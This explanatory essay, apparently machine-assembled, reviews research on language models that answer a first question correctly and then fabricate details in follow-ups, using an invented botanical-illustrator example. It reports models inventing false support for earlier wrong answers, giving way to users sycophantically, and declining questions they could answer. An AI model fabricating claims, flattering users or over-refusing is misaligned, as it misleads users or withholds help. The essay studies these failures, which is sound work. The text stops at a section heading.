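# Confident first answers and fabricated follow-ups in multi-turn dialogue

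## What a follow-up asks of a model, and when it should decline

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Most people encounter one as a chatbot, and they usually ask it more than one question. A model can answer the first question correctly and then, as the questions become more specific, give details it has no basis for. These details are usually called hallucinations. A plainer word is fabrication, which means a specific claim that the model presents as fact without support in its own knowledge, in the conversation or in a source.

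In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot who Tilda Brennecke was. The chatbot correctly replies that she was a German botanical illustrator who drew the plates for an 1880s guide to the plants of the Harz mountains. The user asks how she learned to draw. The only record is one line in a regional dictionary of biography, which says that her father, a lithographer in Goslar, taught her. The chatbot gives that answer, which is also correct but barely within what the model has learned. The user then asks where she exhibited. No surviving document mentions an exhibition, but the chatbot replies in the same even tone that she showed eleven watercolours in Leipzig in 1891 and won a silver medal.

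A turn is one user message and the reply to it, so this conversation has three. The history at any point is all the earlier turns. The questions about her training and her exhibitions are follow-ups, which build on an earlier answer. At the third turn, the chatbot should have abstained, which means withholding a direct answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of the ability to abstain, counts a reply as an abstention if it admits a lack of knowledge, expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable. A partial answer can also qualify. Declining the question about her training, which the chatbot could answer correctly, would have been over-abstention.

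*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test built from multi-turn conversations, counts a claim as hallucinated when neither the knowledge stored in the model nor the documents in the conversation support it. By this definition, a lucky guess is still a fabrication, while a mistake the model learned from a bad source is a different kind of error. A model's earlier fabrication also cannot count as support, because then the invented silver medal would justify a story about the prize ceremony.

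Fan and colleagues found the same problem in law, research, medicine and programming. They put 950 opening questions to a range of models and had another model write the follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best, with a hallucination rate of about 30%. Without search, its rate was about 60%. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5.

### How a chat model produces a reply

The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its chat models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages (OpenAI, 2025). Each message has content and a role, which records whether it came from the user, the application's developer, the model or a tool such as a search program. Software converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes them.

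The model then repeats one step. It takes in all the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and the step begins again. For a history *h* and a reply made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *h*) = P(*y*₁ | *h*) × P(*y*₂ | *h*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *h*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

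Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it, including the words the model has just produced. Suppose the third reply about Brennecke has reached "She exhibited in". Most of the probability is now on places and dates, because that is how such sentences usually continue. Leipzig is a reasonable guess for a German artist of the period, whether or not any text connects her with the city. Saying "I know of no exhibition" would have been easier a few words earlier. A model can still break off and correct itself, and some models reason in hidden text before they write the visible answer, which gives them a chance to notice that they lack the information. But they generate that reasoning token by token in the same way.

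A model also has to generate the end of its reply. In OpenAI's format, it produces both the content of its message and the signal that its turn is over. After "I know of no exhibition", it could therefore end its turn or continue with a longer reply.

When the third question arrives, the input contains both earlier replies word for word, and the model has no separate memory of having given them. (Software often saves intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, but the result is the same as if the model had read everything afresh.) Unless the model expressed doubt at the time, the text doesn't show how well founded each reply was. The solid answer about the Harz plates and the one about the Goslar lithographer, which the model barely knew, therefore appear equally reliable.

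Two practical details matter for experiments. Developers can submit messages in the model's role that the model never wrote, so a researcher can put a wrong answer or an "I don't know" in the history and observe what follows. Also, a very long conversation may not fit in the model's context window. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT then shortens the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know what was removed. The removed text can include a caution from the first turn.

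### Which first answer, which continuation, which question

How to interpret a later fabrication depends heavily on whether the first answer was right. If the chatbot had first called Brennecke a sculptor, an invented exhibition of bronzes would fit that answer, and telling the truth at the third turn would mean contradicting it. But the chatbot correctly said that she drew plants, and it could have said it knew of no exhibition without contradicting itself. Evidence that wrong answers lead to more wrong answers therefore does not establish that correct answers lead to wrong ones.

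Real replies often mix correct and incorrect claims, which makes them harder to sort. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that cited the real paper for a test called SimpleQA, with correct bibliographic details, but described the test's questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A first answer can be right about what the user asked and wrong about a secondary detail, so an experiment on correct first answers has to check each claim.

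A model may also keep adding details within a single reply or across turns. Within a single reply, nothing interrupts generation, so the chatbot names the illustrator, then her father, then the exhibition, all in one paragraph. Across turns, a new user message comes between replies, and "I don't know" is a natural way to start the next one. The new message can also introduce an assumption, as "Where did she exhibit?" presupposes that she did.

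Follow-ups also tend to get harder, because people move from the well known to the obscure. In the conversations of Fan and colleagues, a model played the user and wrote each new question from the history, so later questions depended on earlier answers. A higher fabrication rate at the third turn than at the first could come from the history or from harder questions. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask the model the same third question with and without the history.

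The follow-up itself may not have an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the cases where a model should abstain into six kinds, and most of them can come up in a conversation about Brennecke. The user might ask where she exhibited, which nobody knows. A question about why she gave up drawing after moving to Vienna has a false premise if she never moved. A question about the size of the original is unclear if the user doesn't say which plate they mean, and a question can also lack background that the user should have supplied. The owner of her drawings may have changed since the model's training ended, and whether she was better than her rivals is a matter of taste. When a question of fact is unanswerable, the reason is usually a false premise, missing information or an answer that nobody has.

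In a middle case, the question has an answer, but the model's training data did not include it. For example, an 1891 newspaper might have reported an exhibition, but the archive that holds the report was never part of that data. The model should still abstain, and this does not count as over-abstention because the model could not have answered correctly.

### Measuring fabrication and abstention

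Three measures follow from these terms. The fabrication rate is the share of checkable claims that lack support. Fan and colleagues compute it by dividing the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims their system could extract and verify. In programming, they instead judge each response as a whole. Because they cannot see what a model knows, they instruct it to cite a source for each factual claim, and they count the claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. The abstention rate on unanswerable questions is the share of those questions that the model declines, which Kirichenko and colleagues call recall. The over-abstention rate is the share of questions the model could have answered correctly but declined.

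Any one of these can mislead badly. Suppose a model gets 100 follow-ups, 40 unanswerable and 60 within its knowledge. Each answer contains one claim, and the model is right whenever it answers one of the 60.

| Invented model | Fabrication rate | Abstention rate on the 40 | Over-abstention rate on the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40% (40 of 100 claims) | 0% | 0% |
| Declines everything | none (no claims made) | 100% | 100% |
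| Declines 30 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 | 16% (10 of 64) | 75% | 10% |
| Declines 36 of the 40 and 42 of the 60 | 18% (4 of 22) | 90% | 70% |

The model that declines every question scores best if only abstention is measured, and the model that answers every question scores perfectly if only over-abstention is measured, despite its 40 fabrications. The last two models have almost the same fabrication rate, but one of them refuses most of the questions it could have answered. A model can also lower its fabrication rate by padding its replies with true statements. If a reply contains one invented exhibition, the rate is 50% with one true statement and 10% with nine, but the user who asked about exhibitions is no better off.

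Kirichenko and colleagues check for over-abstention through precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. The third model in the table abstains 36 times, 30 of them appropriately, so its precision is 83%. If it had 600 questions within its knowledge instead of 60 and behaved the same way, its precision would drop to 33% while its over-abstention rate stayed at 10%. Another weakness here is that questions are labeled as answerable or not without regard to what the model knows. If a model declines an answerable question because it does not know the answer, the abstention still counts as inappropriate.

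A broad definition of abstention can also count fabrications as abstentions. A grader could pass "She may have exhibited in Leipzig in 1891" because it expresses uncertainty, even though Leipzig and 1891 are invented. The graders are also language models and make mistakes. The *AbstentionBench* grader was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The *HALLUHARD* grader agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference on either test.

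### What developers ask for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. An earlier revision, from August 2026, is more relevant to follow-ups. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

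The October 2025 edition stated more concretely that a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the rest, or decline if there is no way to proceed. It also gave the model's own earlier messages no authority as instructions, so the model is free to depart from them, though they remain in its input. Both points probably still hold. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

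In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be honest as well as exceptionally helpful. The essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes two of the constitution's honesty clauses. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and it should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true.

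Both companies' standards imply much the same reply to the question about Brennecke's exhibitions. The chatbot should say it knows of none, repeat what it does know if that helps, and perhaps suggest a regional archive. The standards do not specify how many good answers a developer should give up to prevent one fabrication. They also describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

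There are four competing explanations for why a model invents the exhibition anyway. The first is that the model stays consistent with its earlier text, so after two confident answers about Brennecke it keeps writing as someone who knows her life would. The second is that answering two questions sets a pattern that makes a third answer more likely than a refusal, whatever the subject. The third is that a familiar name suppresses "I don't know" even when the model lacks the particular fact. The fourth is that training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, in which case the model would have invented the exhibition even if the user had asked about it first.

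## First view: the model defends what it has already said

On the first view, a model tends to stick to what it has already written. Once a claim is in the conversation, words that fit it become more probable and words that contradict it become less so, and the model may produce a false detail simply because it fits. This effect is called consistency pressure. "Defends" is shorthand, since the effect doesn't require pride or a motive. The model has learned from a large body of human writing, in which someone who says "no" usually goes on to give reasons and seldom takes it back in the next sentence.

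The view's main attraction is its prediction that a model, asked in a fresh conversation about a detail it invented, may well reject that detail because the earlier statement it was invented to fit is gone. If the model had invented the detail only because it lacked the fact, it should know no more in the fresh conversation than it did before.

### A false factorisation

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They chose questions that met two conditions. One was that the model would commit to an answer early, so they used yes/no questions, which invite the answer before the explanation. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" on 95.67% of the questions, and ChatGPT's was on 98.40%.

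The other condition was that a model could not solve the problem in one step. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and some problems need a chain of steps that grows with the size of the input. The proof of this relies on standard conjectures in complexity theory and covers only inputs above a certain difficulty. A model that answers such a question in its first token will sometimes be wrong, and the wrong word then stays in the text while the model writes its explanation.

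The researchers prepared three sets of 500 questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, using random primes between 1,000 and 20,000. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the answer was always no. The third listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another, and the answer was again always no. To support a wrong answer, a model would have to give a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight, all of which can be checked. The models supplied a justification whenever they were wrong.

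GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime, although it is. An explanation of why a number is not prime normally gives its factors, but 9677 has none apart from 1 and itself. GPT-4 could therefore either retract its answer or give a false factorisation, and it wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it is not.

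In one of the senator questions, GPT-4 was asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It said yes and named John P. Hale. It correctly added that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827, but then claimed that he went on to the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In a new session, it answered that his alma mater was Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania. GPT-4 gave the correct college both times, but in the first session it also invented a law degree that supported its "yes".

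Zhang and colleagues checked every wrong answer by extracting the supporting claim and asking the same model in a new session whether it was true. If the model rejected the claim, they counted it as a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim generated to fit an earlier one. They also repeated the original questions with the added instruction "Let's think step by step", which leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

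| Questions (500 per set) | Model | Wrong answers | False claims rejected in a new session | Wrong answers with step-by-step prompt | False claims rejected in a new session, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 | 37 | 35 |
| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 | 2 | 0 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 | 0 | none to check |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 | 0 | none to check |
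| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 | 21 | 20 |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 | 139 | 123 |

On average across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67.37%. (The ChatGPT figure should be closer to 66%, because the paper reports 98 out of 153 as 68.6% instead of 64.1%.) The models differed greatly on the primes, where GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its false factors, while ChatGPT accepted most of its own even in a new session, so its trouble there may have been plain arithmetic.

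The models' overall accuracy is harder to interpret. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%, while random guessing would average 50%. The design may account for part of this. Each set had one fixed correct answer, always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the senators and flights. Zhang and colleagues chose these answers because a wrong answer in that direction produces a specific claim to check. But a model that tends to answer "no" when asked whether a number is prime, whatever the number, will get almost every question wrong in a set of primes and would get almost every one right in a set of composite numbers. The error rates therefore cannot show how often these models misjudged such questions in general.

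That problem weakens the central result less, because the central result concerns only what follows a wrong answer. However, the correct verdict on a false factor or a nonexistent flight is always "no", so a model inclined to say "no" to short checking questions could pass without working anything out. ChatGPT evidently had no such habit with factors. The figures on primes and flights do not show whether GPT-4 had it, but the habit is a hard way to explain the Hale example, where GPT-4 named the right college.

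Step-by-step prompting removed most of the errors. GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500, and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. We would expect this if early commitment had caused most of the errors, although the extra reasoning also gives the model more computation. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 still involved a snowballed claim, one it would reject if asked separately (94.9% when averaged over the two sets that had any errors). The number of snowballed claims had been 1,086 before step-by-step prompting.

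The remaining errors occurred in the reasoning instead. In one flight puzzle, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, then based its route on the one that did not exist. Reasoning first gives a model more chances to get the answer right, but each new line of reasoning also has to fit the one before it. The researchers also saw cases where the model reached the right answer through invalid steps.

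They suspected a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. A model learns in training to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including mistakes it has had little practice recovering from. They could not test this because they had no access to the models' probabilities and could not retrain the models. Their check also changed two things at once, removing the earlier answer and asking about the claim directly, so models may simply be better at judging a factorisation than at avoiding a bad one.

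*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a causal test of snowballing on whole responses that a model generated itself, with the model's weights frozen to rule out learning. It attributes snowballing to how models generate text, not to training. According to its full title, hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models.

### Errors that accumulate over many turns

Zhang and colleagues observed snowballing within a single reply, not across turns. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of many turns, using a task so simple that a lack of knowledge could not explain any errors. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. They then named one word per turn, and the model had to reply with the running total.

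Suppose "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. The correct replies are the running totals 88, 57 and −7. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total. If the model wrongly writes 59 at the second turn, −5 at the third still counts as correct.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. If a model gets each step right independently with a constant probability *p*, its chance of a flawless run of *t* steps is *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance drops below one half only at step 69. Qwen3-32B, the best performer among the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, dropped below one half within 15 turns, so its accuracy on individual turns was falling as the conversation went on.

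Length alone could have caused this, since models often do worse on longer inputs. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline must have come from length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier mistakes (or, in this experiment, mistakes attributed to it).

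Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all very large, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of errors rose. One possible reason is that a larger model is better at identifying the kind of text it is continuing, so after a list of unreliable sums it is more likely to predict another unreliable sum.

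This process differs from the one in the prime-number example, because a new addition error does not make an earlier one look right, and the model has nothing to justify. Self-conditioning supports the claim that a model's earlier output shapes its later output, but it is weaker evidence that a model makes things up to back up what it said.

Reasoning before each reply removed the effect in one family of models. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train these models to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning (training that scores outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely). Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The training may have directed the models towards completing the task correctly rather than continuing the text in the most likely way. Or the models may have been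 less exposed to their past output, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

Simply prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning, though the researchers had to insert artificial reasoning into the history, which makes that test less conclusive. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

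Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect outside arithmetic, in records of failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistance), 33% on WebShop (an online shopping task) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These are rough estimates, and the researchers point out that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

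### When recognising the mistake does not help

If consistency pressure works by keeping a model from noticing its errors, pointing out those errors should end the pressure. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Drag* with 11 reasoning models on 8 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and puzzles. Each model attempted a problem from scratch, then attempted it again after reading one or two wrong solutions, which it was told to check first. The problems were moderately hard, and strong models solved them only some of the time.

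On the mathematics sets, most openly available models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 18% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's score did not change with one wrong draft. However, GPT-5 lost 6 points on another competition set.

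Telling the models that the draft was wrong often failed to restore their accuracy. The researchers rewrote the prompt to call the draft "INCORRECT" several times and to warn against copying its answer, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored about 18% on the AIME problems. On one set of general-knowledge questions, however, five of the six models in this test did better with the labelled draft than with no draft. Those questions are multiple choice, so learning that one option is wrong makes them easier.

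The researchers also looked separately at cases where the model had judged the draft incorrect. Nemotron-7B, a model from Nvidia, rose from 68% when working from scratch to 83% on the 2025 AIME problems, but GPT-OSS-20B fell from 40% to 16% on another competition set, even though it had just rejected the draft it was reading. GPT-OSS-20B's drop is more telling because this selection should raise the scores, since a run in which the model spots the error is likely to be one of its better runs.

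In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, so each attempt can be drawn as a tree. The researchers compared attempts by counting how many changes it would take to turn one tree into another. After reading a wrong attempt, the models produced attempts that were closer to it in structure than the ones they made from scratch. Some resemblance generally remained even when a model had correctly rejected the wrong attempt.

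These results go further than the separate-session check, in which GPT-4 in 2023 could recognise many of its false claims once the conversation that produced them was gone. Some of the models here recognised the error immediately, and reading it still made them perform worse. The results also seem to conflict with the finding that thinking eliminated self-conditioning, because these models reason at length too, and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode fell from 55% to 31% on the 2025 AIME problems. The tasks may explain the difference. In the running sum, a model could do its new addition without looking at how it had reached earlier totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to go through the wrong solution step by step.

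The drafts often came from other models, and all were in the user's message. So a model can be drawn towards a mistake even when it has no earlier answer of its own to defend. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B try to improve its own solutions over several rounds, and its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead took the most common answer from several independent attempts, accuracy rose.

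### The user's mistake or the model's

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources directly in *Pigeonholing*. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer appeared in the history as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asked the question again without correcting it. The researchers inserted these replies, typically using the model's most common mistake. The average loss over both conditions was 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming.

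The mathematics figure is an average across three models that behaved very differently from one another, tested on 43 problems about shapes in space. It is a relative loss, so a model that fell from 50% to 31% would count as having lost 38%.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier answer | After two wrong replies under the model's name | After one wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
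| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

For programming, the researchers tested each model on 50 problems that it had failed on its first try. The 40% loss therefore measures the effect of wrong code on problems that were already hard for the model. It would be a mistake to expect the same loss on easier problems.

If models specifically defended their own words, errors attributed to the model should do more harm than errors attributed to the user. In programming, user errors did more harm, with an average loss of 45% compared with 36% for model errors. In mathematics, the two were about equal. Sycophancy, which means giving way to the user at the expense of accuracy, is a separate problem that can look much the same to an observer.

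The first view had better support when the questions were about opinions. Nam and colleagues asked the models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. They then showed each model the answer it did not usually give. When this answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, 28% of the new answers agreed with it, compared with 18% when the user expressed it. This comparison is not quite fair, because the fabricated reply appeared twice and the user's opinion only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which held up best in mathematics, was the most easily swayed by fabricated replies about its opinions, at about 40%.

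Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong replies. In three small models on six multiple-choice tests, one wrong reply reduced accuracy by 10 to 42%, depending on the model, and five reduced it by 24 to 62%. When seven small models answered a set of graduate-level science questions after ten wrong replies, at least three quarters of their errors exactly repeated the inserted error.

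Wrong replies also made the models more uniform, which Nam and colleagues describe as greater confidence. They asked each question 50 times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that chose option *i*. With four options, H is 2 if the model spreads its answers evenly and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Qwen2.5-7B, H fell from 0.58 with no earlier answer to 0.02 after five wrong ones. A developer who asks the same question several times and treats agreement as a sign of reliability would be badly misled here. But "confidence" in this sense is only consistency across attempts, and the researchers did not ask the models how sure they were. Entropy fell about as much after correct answers, so the narrowing comes from having an answer in the history at all.

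### What a correct answer leaves to defend

Strong evidence shows that wrong text in a conversation can lead a model into further mistakes, including some it would otherwise avoid. But nearly all of this evidence starts from a wrong answer. GPT-4 misjudged a prime number, Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals, and the other researchers inserted wrong solutions, code and opinions. This is true even of *MM-Snowball* (2026), whose dialogues look the most like ordinary conversation. The user asks about something that is not in a picture, and later questions refer back to it as "it" or "they". The models tend to stick to what the conversation says when the picture contradicts it.

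GPT-4 had to retract its answer about 9677 or fabricate support for it. The chatbot did not face this choice after its answers about Tilda Brennecke, because they were correct.

The view applies more easily if the first answer was mostly right but contained an error. Suppose the chatbot had identified Brennecke correctly but added, wrongly, that she belonged to an artists' society in Leipzig. If the user then asked about exhibitions, the chatbot would be more likely to invent one in Leipzig, building on a detail that the user had no reason to notice. Some fabrications that seem to follow a correct answer may begin this way.

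When an earlier answer is entirely correct, the view must also assume that admitting ignorance would be inconsistent with well-informed earlier replies. That is plausible, but these experiments offer little support for it. The largest models in the running-sum task were still almost perfect after 99 correct replies. A model could also, in principle, work out or choose an answer in every task, so none measured whether an earlier reply makes a model less willing to say "I don't know".

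## Second view: answering once sets a pattern of answering

On the second view, the chatbot could invent Tilda Brennecke's exhibition even with no earlier claim to support. Language models imitate patterns in their input, and a conversation in which the model has answered every question is a series of examples of answering.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without further training. If the input reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", the likely next word is "Nairobi", even though the input contains no instruction to name capitals. Brown and colleagues showed in 2020 that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could perform new tasks after a few such examples. Part of the mechanism may be induction heads, components of the network that find earlier text that resembles the current text and copy what followed it.

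Models can learn quite shallow lessons from examples. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, summarise a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that examples work largely by showing which inputs to expect, which answers are possible and what format to use. Whether the answers in the examples are correct matters much less. In the list above, every answer is a city. If the next entry is "Atlantis:", a model that follows the pattern will name a city, because no example has shown that "none" is a possible answer.

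The Brennecke conversation so far has the same form, with two questions, each followed by a specific fact. Answering "eleven watercolours in Leipzig" would continue the pattern, while answering "I know of no exhibition" would break it.

The first view holds that the content of an earlier answer influences later ones, while the second holds that answering at all makes the chatbot more likely to answer again, whether or not the earlier content is relevant. Two correct answers about Norwegian rivers should therefore make it more likely to invent an exhibition for Brennecke, even though the rivers have nothing to do with her life. Likewise, a history of "I don't know" should make it more likely to decline.

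### The same last question after different histories

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, which is mainly about models that keep searching when no search can help. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions had unknown answers ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some had false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some lacked necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). They matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, so that a model could not easily tell them apart by their wording.

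They then built conversations of one to nine turns and kept the final question fixed. The earlier questions were all answerable in one version, all unanswerable in another, and a random mix in the third. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and it could search Wikipedia.

When the earlier questions were answerable, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable final question as the conversation grew longer. Abstention also fell, but less, when the earlier questions were mixed, and it held steady or rose slightly when they were unanswerable. Length alone cannot explain the difference, because the conversations grew longer in all three versions. Harder questions cannot explain it either, because the final question stayed the same. Xie and colleagues call this a snowball effect, by which they mean a habit that carries over from turn to turn, not a buildup of false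 claims.

This is the most direct evidence for the second view, but it has weaknesses. When Xie and colleagues tested single questions, GPT-4o-mini with search answered 71.7% of the answerable ones correctly, so the answerable histories probably contained some wrong answers. The model abstained on only 47.6% of the unanswerable questions, which suggests that the unanswerable histories mixed abstentions with fabrications. If the model was copying its own behaviour, that mixture could explain why abstention held steady instead of climbing.

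Search is a further complication because, even on single unanswerable questions, access to it lowered the average abstention rate across nine models from 54.7% to 47.7%. Among the documents GPT-4o-mini retrieved, 20.2% of those for unanswerable questions contained some sign that the question had no good answer, compared with 6.1% of those for answerable questions. A history of answerable turns therefore contained fewer such warnings than a history of unanswerable ones, as well as more successful searches. Xie and colleagues describe the model as carrying forward search patterns.

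The model may also have inferred that this user asks sensible questions. Someone who has asked eight will probably ask a ninth, and a model could lean towards answering for that reason without imitating its own replies. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the earlier questions and change only the replies. Xie and colleagues did not do this, and they did not vary how confident the earlier answers sounded.

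### Examples in the prompts of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-turn experiment on current models, but *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) offers some general support for this view. It reports that earlier refusals, hallucinations and sycophantic replies in a conversation sometimes make a model more likely to repeat the behaviour.

The closest test on newer models comes from Sinha and McDonald, who asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 614 questions about radiology reports. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, and 154 of the questions had no answer in the report. The models could quote the relevant passage or mark the question unanswerable. Sinha and McDonald first gave them no examples, then one answerable example, then two answerable examples, and finally added an unanswerable one.

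| Examples in the prompt | Unanswerable questions answered, average of 13 models | Answerable questions declined, average of 13 models | Unanswerable questions answered, Llama 4 Scout | Unanswerable questions answered, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 16.2% |
| One answerable | 18.3% | 10.8% | 40.3% | 18.8% |
| Two answerable | 17.1% | 10.5% | 34.4% | 20.1% |
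| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 14.3% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 18.2% |

On average, the answerable examples made almost no difference to false answers, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout behaved as the second view predicts. After a single answerable example, it answered 62 of the 154 unanswerable questions, up from 40, and the unanswerable example brought the number down to 19. Claude Opus 5 went from 25 to 31 with two answerable examples, a small change on so few questions. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 40 to 27.

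The unanswerable example had a more consistent effect. It made 12 of the 13 models decline answerable questions more often, but only 7 gave fewer false answers. The models declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered without the example, and about three quarters of those earlier answers had been reasonably good matches for the correct passage. When the models did answer, the quality of their answers hardly changed. So the example affected whether the models answered, which broadly fits the second view, but it didn't make them noticeably better at choosing when to decline.

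These were worked examples in a prompt, each with a short rationale, and the models had not given the answers themselves. The prompt also had at most two answerable examples, far fewer than in a nine-turn conversation. Sinha and McDonald used one fixed set, so they could not separate the effect of an unanswerable example from that of a third example of any kind. The models could read the reports throughout, whereas the chatbot had to judge from memory whether it knew anything about Brennecke's exhibitions.

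### A confident answer and a hedged one

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, varied how confident an earlier answer sounded, although the answer was always wrong. They took an answer that a model had given to a difficult question and inserted it in the conversation history as the model's own reply. One version began with "The answer is", and the other presented the answer as a best guess and added that the model was not sure. The model then received passages on the topic that did not contain the correct answer and had to give a final answer to the same question.

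Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, abstained on about 71% of these questions when there was no earlier answer. Its abstention rate fell to about 52% after the hedged guess (calculated from the paper's adoption rates) and to about 39% after the confident answer. The confident answer had much less effect on two other models. Their abstention rates each fell by 6.7 percentage points, and one of those drops could be due to chance. A fourth model, Nemotron, almost never abstained under any condition.

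Gemma's replies also help to separate the first two views. Without an earlier answer, it abstained on 383 questions. With a confident wrong answer inserted into the history, it still abstained on 190 of them, repeated the inserted answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31; the other two replies failed. The 160 repetitions could mean that Gemma was sticking to its earlier claim, or that it was using the only candidate it had. Neither explains the 31 new wrong answers, which fit the idea that answering once makes the model more likely to answer again. But Pagadala and colleagues sampled only one reply per condition, and some of those 31 would probably have appeared on a second try without the inserted answer.

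On this evidence, most of the lost abstentions came from reusing the old answer, and at most a small share came from a general tendency to answer. The chatbot's third question is different because the conversation contains no earlier answer about exhibitions to reuse.

### Agents that imitate their own actions

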